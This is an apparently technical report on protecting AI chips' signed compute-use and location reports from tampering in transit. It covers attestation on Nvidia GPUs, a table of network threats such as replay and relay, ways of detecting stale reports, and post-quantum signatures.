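# Securing AI Chips' Reports of Compute Use and Location Against Network Attack

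## AI chips that report on their own use, and who can attack the reports in transit

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run large AI models. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in such a chip, or in the firmware that starts and manages it, that reports on or limits the chip's use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines the term a little more widely, to include functions in network cards and switches. Its definition also includes mechanisms that need no new silicon, since a firmware or driver update can sometimes adapt existing security features.

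AI chips that report on their own use are meant to let an outside verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or the other party to a treaty, check the chip operator's claims about its computing. The reports have to reach the verifier over networks, and the operator usually owns part of the route.

### What the chips would report

O'Gara and colleagues, writing up a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, sort the mechanisms into four kinds:

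- **Verifiable training and inference** produces signed statements about the work itself. In the simplest version, compute accounting, meters on the chip count clock cycles or arithmetic operations and the chip signs the count. Workload classification tries to tell AI work from other computing, or training from everyday use of a finished model. Detailed workload verification would establish facts about the model or its data, for example that the developer ran a required safety test.
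- **Verifiable cluster configuration** shows which chips work together.
- **Location verification** shows roughly where a chip is.
- **Offline licensing** limits a chip rather than reporting on it: the chip slows down or stops once it has used up a permitted amount of computation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks per chip for a similar purpose.

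Cluster membership matters because the total for a training run is a sum over many chips. If an operator leaves out a thousand chips, the total will be wrong even if every remaining report is true. Firmware state matters because the firmware reads the meter and could misreport it, so a useful report also identifies the firmware on the chip.

Much of the technology for this reporting does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined operator. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and lists on-chip counting of operations among those that still need research and development. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, already counts operations, memory accesses and power use, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces. Location checks based on signal delay are closer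 to use. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their workloads.

### Why a verifier wants the reports

Compute thresholds are one reason to want chips that report their own use. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), because it presumes such models have high-impact capabilities. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari found no independent technical means in the EU, the US or the UK of checking that a reported total is right, or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Ansari also repeats a calculation from the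 research organisation RAND that a developer could in theory disguise the training of the language model BLOOM, which took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each.

Export controls are the other main reason. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but restricting a sale doesn't show where a chip is a year later. As Ansari notes, the controls rely on someone being able to verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but they provide no way to do either. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also links the difficulty of targeting the controls well to a lack of reliable information among exporters and Commerce Department officials.

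In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researcher Erich Grunewald describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI chips. By December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

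A more distant use is verifying a treaty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They identify six largely independent approaches: security features inside the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that cheats could evade the technical approaches until research has advanced substantially.

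### The building blocks

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A verifier can check a chip's firmware by comparing the fingerprint in the report (the "measurement") with the fingerprint of an approved version.

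A public-key signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone may have. The chip combines the private key with the report to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this report, and changing a single digit makes the check fail. The check does not show when the chip signed, where it was, or whether the reading was accurate.

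The verifier still has to know that the public key belongs to a genuine chip, and it relies on a certificate for this. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) defines a certificate as a signed credential that ties an identity to a public key. The certificate authority that signs it may itself hold a certificate from a higher authority. The chain ends in a root that the verifier has to trust for other reasons. For AI chips, the obvious authority is the manufacturer.

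A nonce is a random number that the verifier draws for a single request. The chip includes it in the signed answer. Since nobody could have known the number beforehand, the chip must have signed after the request went out.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. Two computers agree on temporary keys, and normally at least one proves its identity with a certificate. After that, anyone between them sees only encrypted data and cannot change it without being detected. TLS protects the data only while it travels between the two programs that hold the keys.

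A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor meant to keep its code and data out of reach of the operating system and even the machine's owner. The H100 has one. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, cautions that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions of such technology to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

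Remote attestation combines these parts. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" acts on the result. A regulator could be both verifier and relying party, or it could rely on a manufacturer's service to appraise the evidence.

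### From the chip to the verifier

Suppose a regulator wants last week's operation count from one GPU in a company's data centre. The regulator's server generates a nonce and sends a request. An AI GPU typically has no internet connection of its own. It sits inside a server and exchanges data over an internal link with the server's main processor, called the host. The request and the answer therefore both pass through the host.

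A meter inside the chip supplies the count, and the security hardware adds the firmware measurement and the nonce, then signs the report. The manufacturer designed these parts and signs the firmware. But the operator physically possesses the chip, and an operator who extracted the private key could sign any report it liked.

The report next passes through the host. The operator administers the host's operating system, its drivers and the small program that forwards reports, so the operator can stop, edit or replace that program. The report then crosses the local network, which includes switches, a firewall and perhaps a proxy that inspects outgoing connections. The operator normally runs this network too, but if the operator rents space in someone else's building, the landlord may run part of it. Some AI developers want to cut sensitive machines off from outside networks altogether ("air-gapping").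 O'Gara and colleagues list the conflict between air-gapping and location checks over the internet as an open question.

After leaving the data centre, the report crosses the networks of one or more internet providers, each subject to the law of some state. It ends at the regulator's server, which holds the list of genuine chips, the approved firmware hashes and the record of earlier reports. The verifier controls only the last of the five stages (chip, host, local network, internet and server).

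Large installations may add another step between the chip and the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, such as a large router with many slots, in which only one main slot can reach the verifier and must collect and forward the evidence from all the others. A rack of GPUs that reports through one management server would work similarly, and whoever administers that server would decide which reports it forwards.

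### An attacker at one end of the line

Network security usually starts from different assumptions, which Rescorla and Korver set out in their guidance for writers of internet standards. They assume that the computers at both ends are uncompromised, while the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between them and can read, remove, change or forge packets at will. TLS works well under those assumptions. Rescorla and Korver call protection "extraordinarily difficult" when the attacker controls one of the ends, and they hope at most that a protocol can limit the damage.

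The operator of an AI chip controls one end of the connection that carries the chip's reports, and may be the attacker. A TLS connection from the operator's host to the regulator prevents outsiders from reading or changing a report in transit. It doesn't prevent a dishonest operator from sending a false report, because TLS protects whatever data the operator's program puts into the connection.

Security engineers have dealt with untrustworthy endpoints before. *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2021) suggests extending the 2003 assumptions to cover endpoints that are compromised or malicious, or whose interests differ from the user's. Birkholz and colleagues include the case of a manufacturer that wants to keep an AI model secret from the customer who bought the device containing it. Monitoring is still a large change for chip security because it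 makes the user a possible attacker. Work in that field has mostly protected the user's secrets, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

Perhaps the closest parallel in Rescorla and Korver's guide is non-repudiation, the problem of proving to a third party what someone signed when the other side wants to deny it. In their example of a kiosk, the customer's smartcard holds the signing key but the kiosk owner's screen displays the message, so the customer may read one message and sign another. A chip in an operator's server is in much the same position as the card. Its key may be safe, but everything it receives and sends passes through the operator's equipment.

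Engineers can restore something close to the usual security model, in which two trusted ends communicate over a hostile channel, by treating the security hardware inside the chip as one end and the regulator's server as the other. The host and the local network then become part of the hostile channel, and the standard assumptions apply again as long as the operator can't get the private key. This channel is worse than most because the attacker may own thousands of genuine chips that can each produce a valid signature, decides which of them to switch on, and can cut the connection at any time.

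### Who might attack the reports

An outside eavesdropper reads the traffic without changing it, and has no reason to stop a report from arriving. Competitors and foreign intelligence services are the most likely eavesdroppers, since regular utilisation figures could reveal when a company began a large training run. Eavesdropping harms the operator and perhaps others as well. O'Gara and colleagues worry that even the fear of leaks could lead developers to rush to stay ahead of whoever might be listening.

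A network provider carries the packets, so it can read, drop, delay or redirect them, but it cannot sign a new report without the chip's private key. Providers matter most for location checks, in which the verifier estimates distance from how long an answer takes to arrive. O'Gara and colleagues say that an operator could distort those times more easily by colluding with a provider. They also suggest that verifiers ask providers for network layout data as a cross-check. A provider that supplies this data could also be colluding with the operator.

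The operator has the strongest position on the route, because it administers two of the stages and possesses a third. CNAS uses the word "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including a company that only wants to avoid a regulation. Ansari expects commercial actors to look mainly for logical weaknesses, such as poorly protected firmware or flaws in the code that checks licences, rather than open up chips. An operator can interfere with its own network traffic without breaking into anything.

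A state working with the operator can contribute national carriers, laboratories and money. Under a treaty, as Baker and colleagues describe, a government may have to prove its own compliance and would in turn constrain the companies on its territory. If that government wants to cheat, the company and the carrier would both help it. It could also pay for private fibre or satellite links that shorten signal times. Ansari thinks states can edit the circuits of individual chips but not of thousands, and considers a backdoor introduced during design or manufacture the more serious danger.

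Ansari ranks adversaries by resources in three tiers, from commercial actors to well-funded non-state groups to states. This ranking works for physical attacks, but for attacks in transit, an adversary's position on the network matters at least as much. For example, a small firm can use its own firewall to block a report, while a foreign intelligence service that is only listening at a distant router can't.

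### How much it matters to be caught

Attackers also differ in what discovery would cost them. The 2024 taxonomy of Aarne and colleagues, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt, has three settings:

- In a **minimally adversarial** setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- In a **covertly adversarial** setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught.
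- In an **openly adversarial** setting, they will spend very heavily and do not mind who finds out.

A cloud company that serves domestic customers risks fines and the loss of future chip supplies if it is caught interfering with reports. A state that secretly breaks a treaty benefits only while the other side complies, so discovery would end the advantage. A mechanism that only leaves evidence of interference can therefore be enough against these attackers. CNAS makes this argument for chips that show when they have been tampered with, provided that inspectors can visit occasionally, and Ansari proposes the same standard, modeled on nuclear inspections.

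Evidence is far less useful against a shell company that plans to disappear once the chips have crossed the border, or a government that has already decided to leave the treaty. In both cases, the verifier finds out too late to change anything unless someone can still switch off or seize the chips.

The setting also affects what an attacker can do on the network. An open attacker can unplug the machine, but a covert attacker has to keep plausible reports coming, because a gap attracts attention. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation.

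### What each attack would make the verifier believe

An operator trying to avoid detection will look for the weakest point. Baker and colleagues make the same point about whole verification schemes, whose chance of catching a cheat is roughly that of their weakest check. Most of the weak points between chip and verifier have long been known. Rescorla and Korver describe replay, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the attacker need not understand the message. They also describe an attacker who keeps the credit-card number in someone's order but changes the delivery address. An attacker could similarly pair a genuine signature with the wrong machine's name.

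Relay and delay attacks deserve more attention with AI chips than they get elsewhere, because the verifier draws conclusions from which device answered and how quickly. Interception differs from the other attacks in the table because it misleads the verifier about who else has the information, not about the chip.

| Threat | What the attacker does | What the verifier wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
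| Interception | Copies a report in transit and lets it continue | Nobody else has seen the figures |
| Alteration | Changes a value, such as the operation count or the firmware hash | The chip did less work than it did, or runs approved firmware when it does not |
| Replay | Presents a genuine old report as a current one | The chip is still in the state it was in when it signed |
| Omission | Forwards the reports of some chips, or for some periods, and leaves out the rest | The total covers all the computing |
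| Relay | Passes the challenge to a different genuine chip and returns that chip's answer | The chip under examination answered, and is where it should be |
| Substitution | Puts another message, key, report or device in place of the right one | The report describes this machine or this connection, when it describes another |
| Delay | Holds back a challenge or an answer | An outdated state is the present one or, in a timed location check, the chip may be farther away than it is |
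| Blocking | Stops all messages to or from the chip | A fault or a network outage explains the silence |

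## How a chip signs a report and a verifier checks it

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already sign reports about themselves, but the reports don't include how much computing the chip has done. Nvidia built the feature for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a GPU in someone else's data centre and wants to hide its code and data from the machine's owner. Before the customer's software sends anything secret, it checks that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. A regulator who wanted signed compute reports would need to make the same checks first.

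Much of the design is proprietary. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with patents and talks. They could not determine which of two security processors on the chip produces the report, but they consider the difference unimportant for security because both are inside the protected part of the GPU.

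### From a fused key to a signed report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on each H100. Nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. O'Gara and colleagues would prefer chips to generate their own keys. If the factory instead generates a key elsewhere and copies it onto the chip, everyone has to trust that the factory deleted the original.

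A chain of five certificates connects the chip to Nvidia. It starts with Nvidia's root certificate, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioning authority, the individual device and the key that signs reports. The GPU supplies the last two, and the driver on the host supplies the rest.

When the GPU starts, each piece of firmware checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece before letting it run, a process called secure boot. It begins with code in read-only memory, which is part of the chip's root of trust (the hardware and keys on which every later check depends). The GPU then derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and hashes of the loaded firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. On Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor, the certificates also contain the firmware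 hashes themselves, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

The chip also collects measurements. An H100 report has 64 records, each with a hash of some component's firmware or configuration. According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the measurements include the firmware that starts the GPU (the VBIOS), the state of the fuses, and the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip. Nvidia also measures selected registers. Hashing all of the GPU's memory would be impractical because its contents change constantly, so nobody could know the right hash in advance.

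The chip assembles a report containing the verifier's nonce, the measurements, and a block that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions, then signs the entire report with the attestation key. The messages follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF.

### Checking the report

Gu and colleagues describe the verifier's work in roughly this order:

1. The verifier collects the certificate chain and replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy. The host's driver supplied the original, and a compromised driver could have supplied a false one.
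2. It checks each signature in the chain and asks Nvidia's certificate-status service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. This service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).
3. It requests the report and checks the signature against the attestation certificate.
4. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) for each. A RIM is a signed file of the hashes that Nvidia expects for that version, with a certificate chain of its own.
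5. It compares the 64 records with the expected hashes. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The verifier can run these checks itself with Nvidia's open-source software, or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). According to Nvidia's *nras releases*, the service became generally available in July 2023 with support for the H100. It returns a signed verdict with an overall pass or fail and separate results for each GPU. The verdict is formatted as an Entity Attestation Token, an internet standard by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025).

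Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields for each GPU in version 3.0 of the verdict:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Freshness | The nonce, and whether the one in the report matches it |
| Identity | Hardware model, unique device number, firmware maker |
| Certificates | Status, expiry date and any reason for revocation, for the device's chain and both RIM chains |
| Signature | Whether it is valid, and whether the firmware hash in the certificate matches the report |
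| Firmware | Driver and VBIOS versions, whether the verifier could fetch and validate the RIMs, whether the measurements match |
| State | Whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is on |
| Connections | Identifiers of the GPU's links to switches (optional) |

The remaining few fields record the issuer of the verdict and intermediate checks. None gives an operation count, a utilisation figure or a location.

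### What the signature covers

The chip's signature covers the measurements, the version block and the nonce. Nvidia's signature on the verdict covers Nvidia's conclusions about them. Neither covers anything the host adds afterwards.

Readings such as a GPU's utilisation, power and temperature are called telemetry. Suppose a monitoring program on the host reads the utilisation through the driver and sends the regulator the figure "35%" with a fresh attestation report. The report proves that a genuine GPU started with approved firmware, but it does not prove that the 35% is accurate. As the reply in the forum thread explains, Nvidia's attestation does not check the host's kernel driver directly, so an operator could edit the driver or the monitoring program to report 90% utilisation as 35%, and every signature would still be valid.

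One remedy is to attest the host as well. The operator would run the driver and the monitoring program in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment whose contents the main processor can measure, signing the result. A verifier could then recognise the exact software that handled the figure. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's evidence itself, passes the GPU's evidence to NRAS and combines the results (Intel, 2026).

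Problems would remain between the chip and that software. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of their commands but leave details of the message queue readable in shared memory. A hostile host could change those details to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The source of the figure is also weak. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can directly control and reset ordinary performance counters. In confidential mode, the H100 switches its performance counters off because they could leak information about a customer's work, so the mode with the strongest protection provides the least information about use. Nvidia's tools can also attest a GPU outside confidential mode, but the driver then runs on an ordinary host that the operator controls.

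Attestation also describes a GPU only at the moment of the check. Nvidia says this is typically a one-time event at startup. If a GPU passes on Monday morning, the verifier still doesn't know what the GPU did for the rest of the week.

### What a signed compute report would need

A trustworthy operation count has to come from a meter inside the same protected boundary as the signing key. Ansari describes several ways to build one. Manufacturers could adapt the H100's existing counters and add logic for limits. They could spread many small metering blocks over the chip, which gives redundancy but leaves each block physically exposed. Or they could put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. A single enclosure is easier to harden but is a single point of failure.

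The choice of unit affects what the verifier learns:

- **Clock cycles** are simple to count. They show how long a chip ran and at what speed, but an idle chip can use as many as a busy one.
- **Arithmetic operations** match the legal thresholds. The designers would have to decide how to count operations at different numerical precisions, and whether to include repeated or wasted work.
- **Memory and network transfers** say less about the total, but they help to tell training from other work.

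O'Gara and colleagues want secure meters to cover all of these except clock cycles, and also to cover instructions and the use of tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices). Several meters would probably make cheating harder, since a false operation count would also have to be consistent with the measured memory traffic.

The chip should store its running total in a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase and that survives loss of power. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would overflow a 64-bit counter in about five hours, so it would have to count in larger units, such as billions of operations. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying the total to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for a last copy if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an operator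 could cut the power 59 minutes after each copy and erase almost all of the work from the record. Rounding the total up at every restart would also remove the incentive to cut the power.

The report would then contain the device's identity, the firmware measurements, the total, its unit, and a nonce or a time, all under one signature. If the chip signed the firmware measurements and the total separately, an attacker could pair measurements from one chip or moment with a total from another. A chip with its own clock could sign the time, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers might slow or speed up the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

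Someone also has to examine the metering firmware to confirm that it counts correctly, because a measurement shows only which version is running. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, likewise argues that software hashes in general are meaningful only when tied to something like an audit.

Even an accurate total doesn't show which model the computing was used for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims 80% of the computing in its own data centre serves users, when the whole facility is training one model. The companion paper *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that guarantee processors attach a signed "receipt" to each intermediate result, such as a piece of the model's weights, stating how much computing went into it. A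 verifier could trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began and add up the computing they list.

A developer could evade this by bringing in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary data. The proposed answer is to record the hash and size of everything that enters from outside. *Technical Options* estimates that the log for a million separate sources would take up only roughly 30 megabytes. But a hash does not reveal what the data is, so someone would still have to inspect the data behind suspicious entries, which the developer may not want to show.

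### Interference in transit

An attacker without the chip's private key gains nothing by changing a figure after the chip has signed it, and would do better to change it beforehand. A design in which host software gives the chip the figure to sign would therefore provide almost no protection.

Attaching another device's certificate doesn't work either, because the public key in it will not match the signature. But an attacker could send the other device's report and certificate together, and both would be genuine. The verifier can catch this only if it knows which device number to expect. O'Gara and colleagues propose a registry of public keys for this purpose, which the verifier would compare with ownership records. (A device number still doesn't show which machine the chip is in, or whether someone has stolen its key.)

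An attacker who cannot forge the chip's signature might try to forge the verdict instead. NRAS signs its verdicts, and Nvidia publishes the key for checking them at a web address. A forged verdict fails the check if the regulator fetches the key over its own connection or checks the service's certificate against a stored root. But if the regulator accepts whatever key arrives with the verdict, the operator can sign a false passing verdict with its own key. The nonce in the verdict must also be one the regulator chose.

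An operator can carry out a simpler version of this attack without forging anything. Nvidia's local verifier is meant for customers who check a GPU for their own protection and so have no reason to falsify the result. When an operator runs the same program and tells a regulator that the GPU passed, the regulator has only the operator's word. The regulator needs either the chip's original signed report or a verdict signed by a service it trusts.

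Outdated reference values can make a verifier reject a GPU it should accept or accept one it should reject. The verifier chooses the RIM that matches the version in the report, so a GPU running old firmware is checked against that version's genuine hashes and passes. If that version had a flaw in its meter, a valid attestation would not reveal it. The verifier therefore needs its own list of versions it still accepts, and an attacker on the network must not be able to block updates to that list.

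An honest operator can also fail attestation. Nvidia gave some GPUs of the H100's generation a repair feature that permanently turns off faulty memory channels by setting fuses. The repair changed the measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate. In its notice about the problem, Nvidia warned that a failed attestation might come from this feature and not from a security compromise. The Trusted Computing Group worries about such errors because one bad result could wrongly condemn hardware worth millions. A regulator would have to avoid treating the first mismatch as proof of cheating.

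A network attacker probably has most to gain from interfering with revocation checks. In a sample verdict that Intel publishes for two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, the device certificates expire on the last day of the year 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw trust from a compromised chip. An attacker could hide a revocation by replaying an old response that listed the certificate as good. Nvidia's verifier prevents this by including a nonce in its status requests, but a flag can turn the nonce off, according to the copy of the software's documentation on Socket, a software-security site. A regulator should make sure that the nonce is on.

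The attacker could also block the status service. The verifier must then choose between rejecting every chip during an outage and accepting chips that Nvidia may have revoked. Rejecting every chip is safer, but it lets anyone who can block the service make checks fail. It's better to keep the attacker away from this connection by running the checks on the regulator's own server, whose requests to Nvidia never cross the operator's network.

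### Checking locally or through Nvidia's service

Nvidia recommends its online service in a guide titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The recommendation makes sense for a customer who could otherwise run the checks only on a rented machine, but it's less convincing for a regulator with its own secure server.

Every check that relies on NRAS requires Nvidia's service to be available. Intel's combined service returns no verdict when NRAS is down, and the nonce can expire before the check finishes if there is a long delay. Intel also offers a local verifier for the GPU evidence, which removes the call to the attestation service but still depends on Nvidia for the RIMs and the certificate status. A regulator could store RIMs in advance, but a stored certificate status is of little use because the actual status may have changed since.

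A regulator that checks reports locally can also keep the original reports, apply its own rules about old firmware, and repeat a check later if someone disputes the result. However, it must maintain the software and learn about cases like the memory repair.

Both methods still require the verifier to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia controls the root key, the device certificates, the firmware signatures and the reference values. A government that could compel Nvidia to sign firmware that undercounts could also make it publish matching reference values, and both kinds of check would pass. A domestic regulator may accept this risk, but a foreign treaty partner would have much more reason to object. The Trusted Computing Group discusses a similar case, in which a state forces a cloud provider to install compromised software, and concludes that opaque hashes offer no meaningful assurance there.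 It suggests independent audits and publishing the software with a public log that nobody can rewrite. The log would stop an operator from installing a malicious version and then hiding it, though it would not guarantee that anyone had inspected the software.

### Post-quantum signatures

All of these checks assume that nobody can work out a private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do this for the elliptic-curve and RSA signatures in use today, and its owner could then sign false reports for any chip without touching it. Post-quantum signatures are based on mathematical problems that researchers believe quantum computers cannot solve efficiently.

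The standards for device attestation already include post-quantum signature schemes. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) lists two new ones, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. SPDM 1.4 does not support hybrid use, in which a device signs with both an old and a new scheme so that an attacker would have to break both.

Products are further behind. Nvidia's current network devices, including the NVLink6 switch and the ConnectX-9 network card, still use SPDM 1.1 for attestation, according to Nvidia's 2026 documentation, and Nvidia lists elliptic-curve signatures for the parts of its switch systems. The H100's device key is also an elliptic-curve key, and Nvidia fuses it during manufacture, so moving to a post-quantum key would probably require new chips. Those chips could use Caliptra 2.1, an open-source root of trust for data-centre processors that Microsoft presented in October 2025. It has hardware for ML-DSA,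 according to the CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project.

Speed and size do not look like serious obstacles. Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy, in *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*, added ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of the scheme, to a widely used attestation system. They had to use a security module in firmware, because they found no commercial hardware module with post-quantum signatures. They measured these results on an emulated Arm board:

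| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Time to produce a signed report (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 256 | 256 | 0.72 |
| ECDSA P-256 (elliptic curve) | 64 | 64 | 0.28 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 0.72 |

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that the change adds no delay, which is true compared with RSA. But the elliptic-curve scheme, which is the closer comparison for Nvidia's devices, was more than twice as fast. Half a second would hardly matter for a weekly compute report. A chain of five ML-DSA-87 certificates plus the report's own signature would need about 41 kilobytes for keys and signatures. For 100,000 GPUs this comes to about 4 gigabytes, which a data centre can send in seconds.

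SLH-DSA would be a more cautious choice because it relies only on hash functions, but signing with it is far slower. *Performance Analysis and Deployment Considerations of Post-Quantum Cryptography for Consumer Electronics* (2025) benchmarked a compact version of SPHINCS+, the scheme on which SLH-DSA is based. Even at its lowest security level, it took about 1,000 times as long as ML-DSA-87 to sign a short message.

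## How old, missing and reordered reports are detected

If a chip signs its running total of compute use on Monday, the signature is still valid on Friday, when the true total is higher. An operator can therefore hide the work done since Monday without forging anything, by saving Monday's report and sending it again.

The standard by Birkholz and colleagues defines a report as fresh if it still reflects the latest state of the device. A verifier can never be sure of this, because the state may change just after the device signs the report. In practice, the verifier sets a maximum age and rejects any report that is older or that it cannot date. The standard describes three ways to date a report: nonces, timestamps and epoch markers.

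### Nonces, timestamps and epoch markers

With a nonce, the verifier measures a report's age on its own clock, so the chip doesn't need one. If the verifier sends the nonce at 12:00:00 and the signed answer arrives at 12:00:05, the chip must have signed it within those five seconds.

The figures in the report may still be older than the signature. If a chip copies its meter into a buffer once an hour, a report signed five seconds ago could contain a 59-minute-old count. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a device with a trustworthy timer could also sign the interval between taking a reading and signing it. The verifier would add that interval to the five seconds to get the reading's age. It would be simpler to have the firmware read the meter only after the nonce arrives.

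Detecting old reports also depends on who chooses the nonce. When Intel's service checks a GPU but not its host processor, Intel's client software generates the nonce. An operator that runs the client could therefore submit an old report with the nonce it contains, and the two would match. *Freshness for Remote Attestation* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, would let a regulator issue the nonce itself and look for it in the verdict. Verdicts can also become outdated, and the one in Intel's sample expires after 300 seconds.

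With timestamps, the chip signs the time along with the report, so the verifier doesn't have to send a request first. The maximum age has to allow for some disagreement between the chip's and verifier's clocks. It is harder to provide a clock that the operator can't set, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have access only to a clock outside their protected boundary. A fast clock is more dangerous than a slow one, which only makes honest reports look old. If the operator could move the chip's clock forward by a day, the chip would sign Tuesday's report on Monday, and the operator could send that report on Tuesday while the chip did unreported work.

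Epoch markers are a compromise in which a central server sends the same marker to everyone at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and each chip includes the latest one in its report. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for this, and it calls the server the "Epoch Bell". The verifier keeps a short list of recent markers, which has to be longer if the network is slow or the intervals are short.

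An attacker who could alter the epoch markers could hold everyone in one epoch indefinitely, so the chips and the verifier need to authenticate the markers. Even authenticated markers can be delayed, and if a compromised router held them back on their way to the verifier, the verifier might accept an old report as current. A regulator can avoid this by issuing the markers from its own server. The operator could then delay only the markers going to its chips, which would make its reports look older than they are.

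| | Nonce | Timestamp | Epoch marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip stores** | The nonce, until it has answered | The time, on a protected clock | The latest marker |
| **Verifier stores** | Every nonce still awaiting an answer | The maximum age, and the time of each chip's last report | A short list of recent markers |
| **If the clock fails** | The chip is unaffected, but the verifier can't enforce its time limit | Reports carry the wrong time | If the server's clock stops, no new epoch begins and old reports stay acceptable |
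| **If the chip loses power** | It needs a new nonce | The clock stops unless it has a battery | It waits for the next marker, unless it saved the last one |
| **If the connection fails** | The chip can't produce a fresh report until the connection returns | The chip can keep signing dated reports and deliver them later | The chip keeps using its last marker, and its reports soon look stale |

Nonces seem the best default for regular compute reports. They require the verifier to store more data, but Nvidia's nonces are 32 bytes long, so 100,000 outstanding requests would take up only 3.2 megabytes. Timestamps or markers are more useful for isolated data centres, where a round trip for every report is inconvenient.

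Nonces and timestamps can also be combined. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device with a tamper-proof clock that isn't set to the right time. One exchange with a nonce establishes how far off the clock is, and timestamps are enough after that. An AI chip could repeat the exchange whenever it restarts, so its clock would not have to keep running through a power cut.

None of this shows which chip answered, because an operator can pass a fresh nonce to another genuine chip.

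### Daily figures and running totals

Freshness checks protect the verifier from old reports but not from missing ones. The harm from a missing report depends on what the other reports contain.

For example, a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 80% load does about 6.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Its running total is 6.9 × 10²⁰ after day 10 and about 7.6 × 10²⁰ after day 11.

Suppose the reports have no nonce or date, and the operator sends day 10's report again on day 11. If the reports contain running totals, the verifier sees 6.9 × 10²⁰ twice and concludes that the chip was idle on day 11. Replaying day 5's report wouldn't work better, because the total would go down, which is impossible for a genuine counter. If the reports contain daily figures instead, the operator can present the figure from any earlier day when the chip did little work as day 11's.

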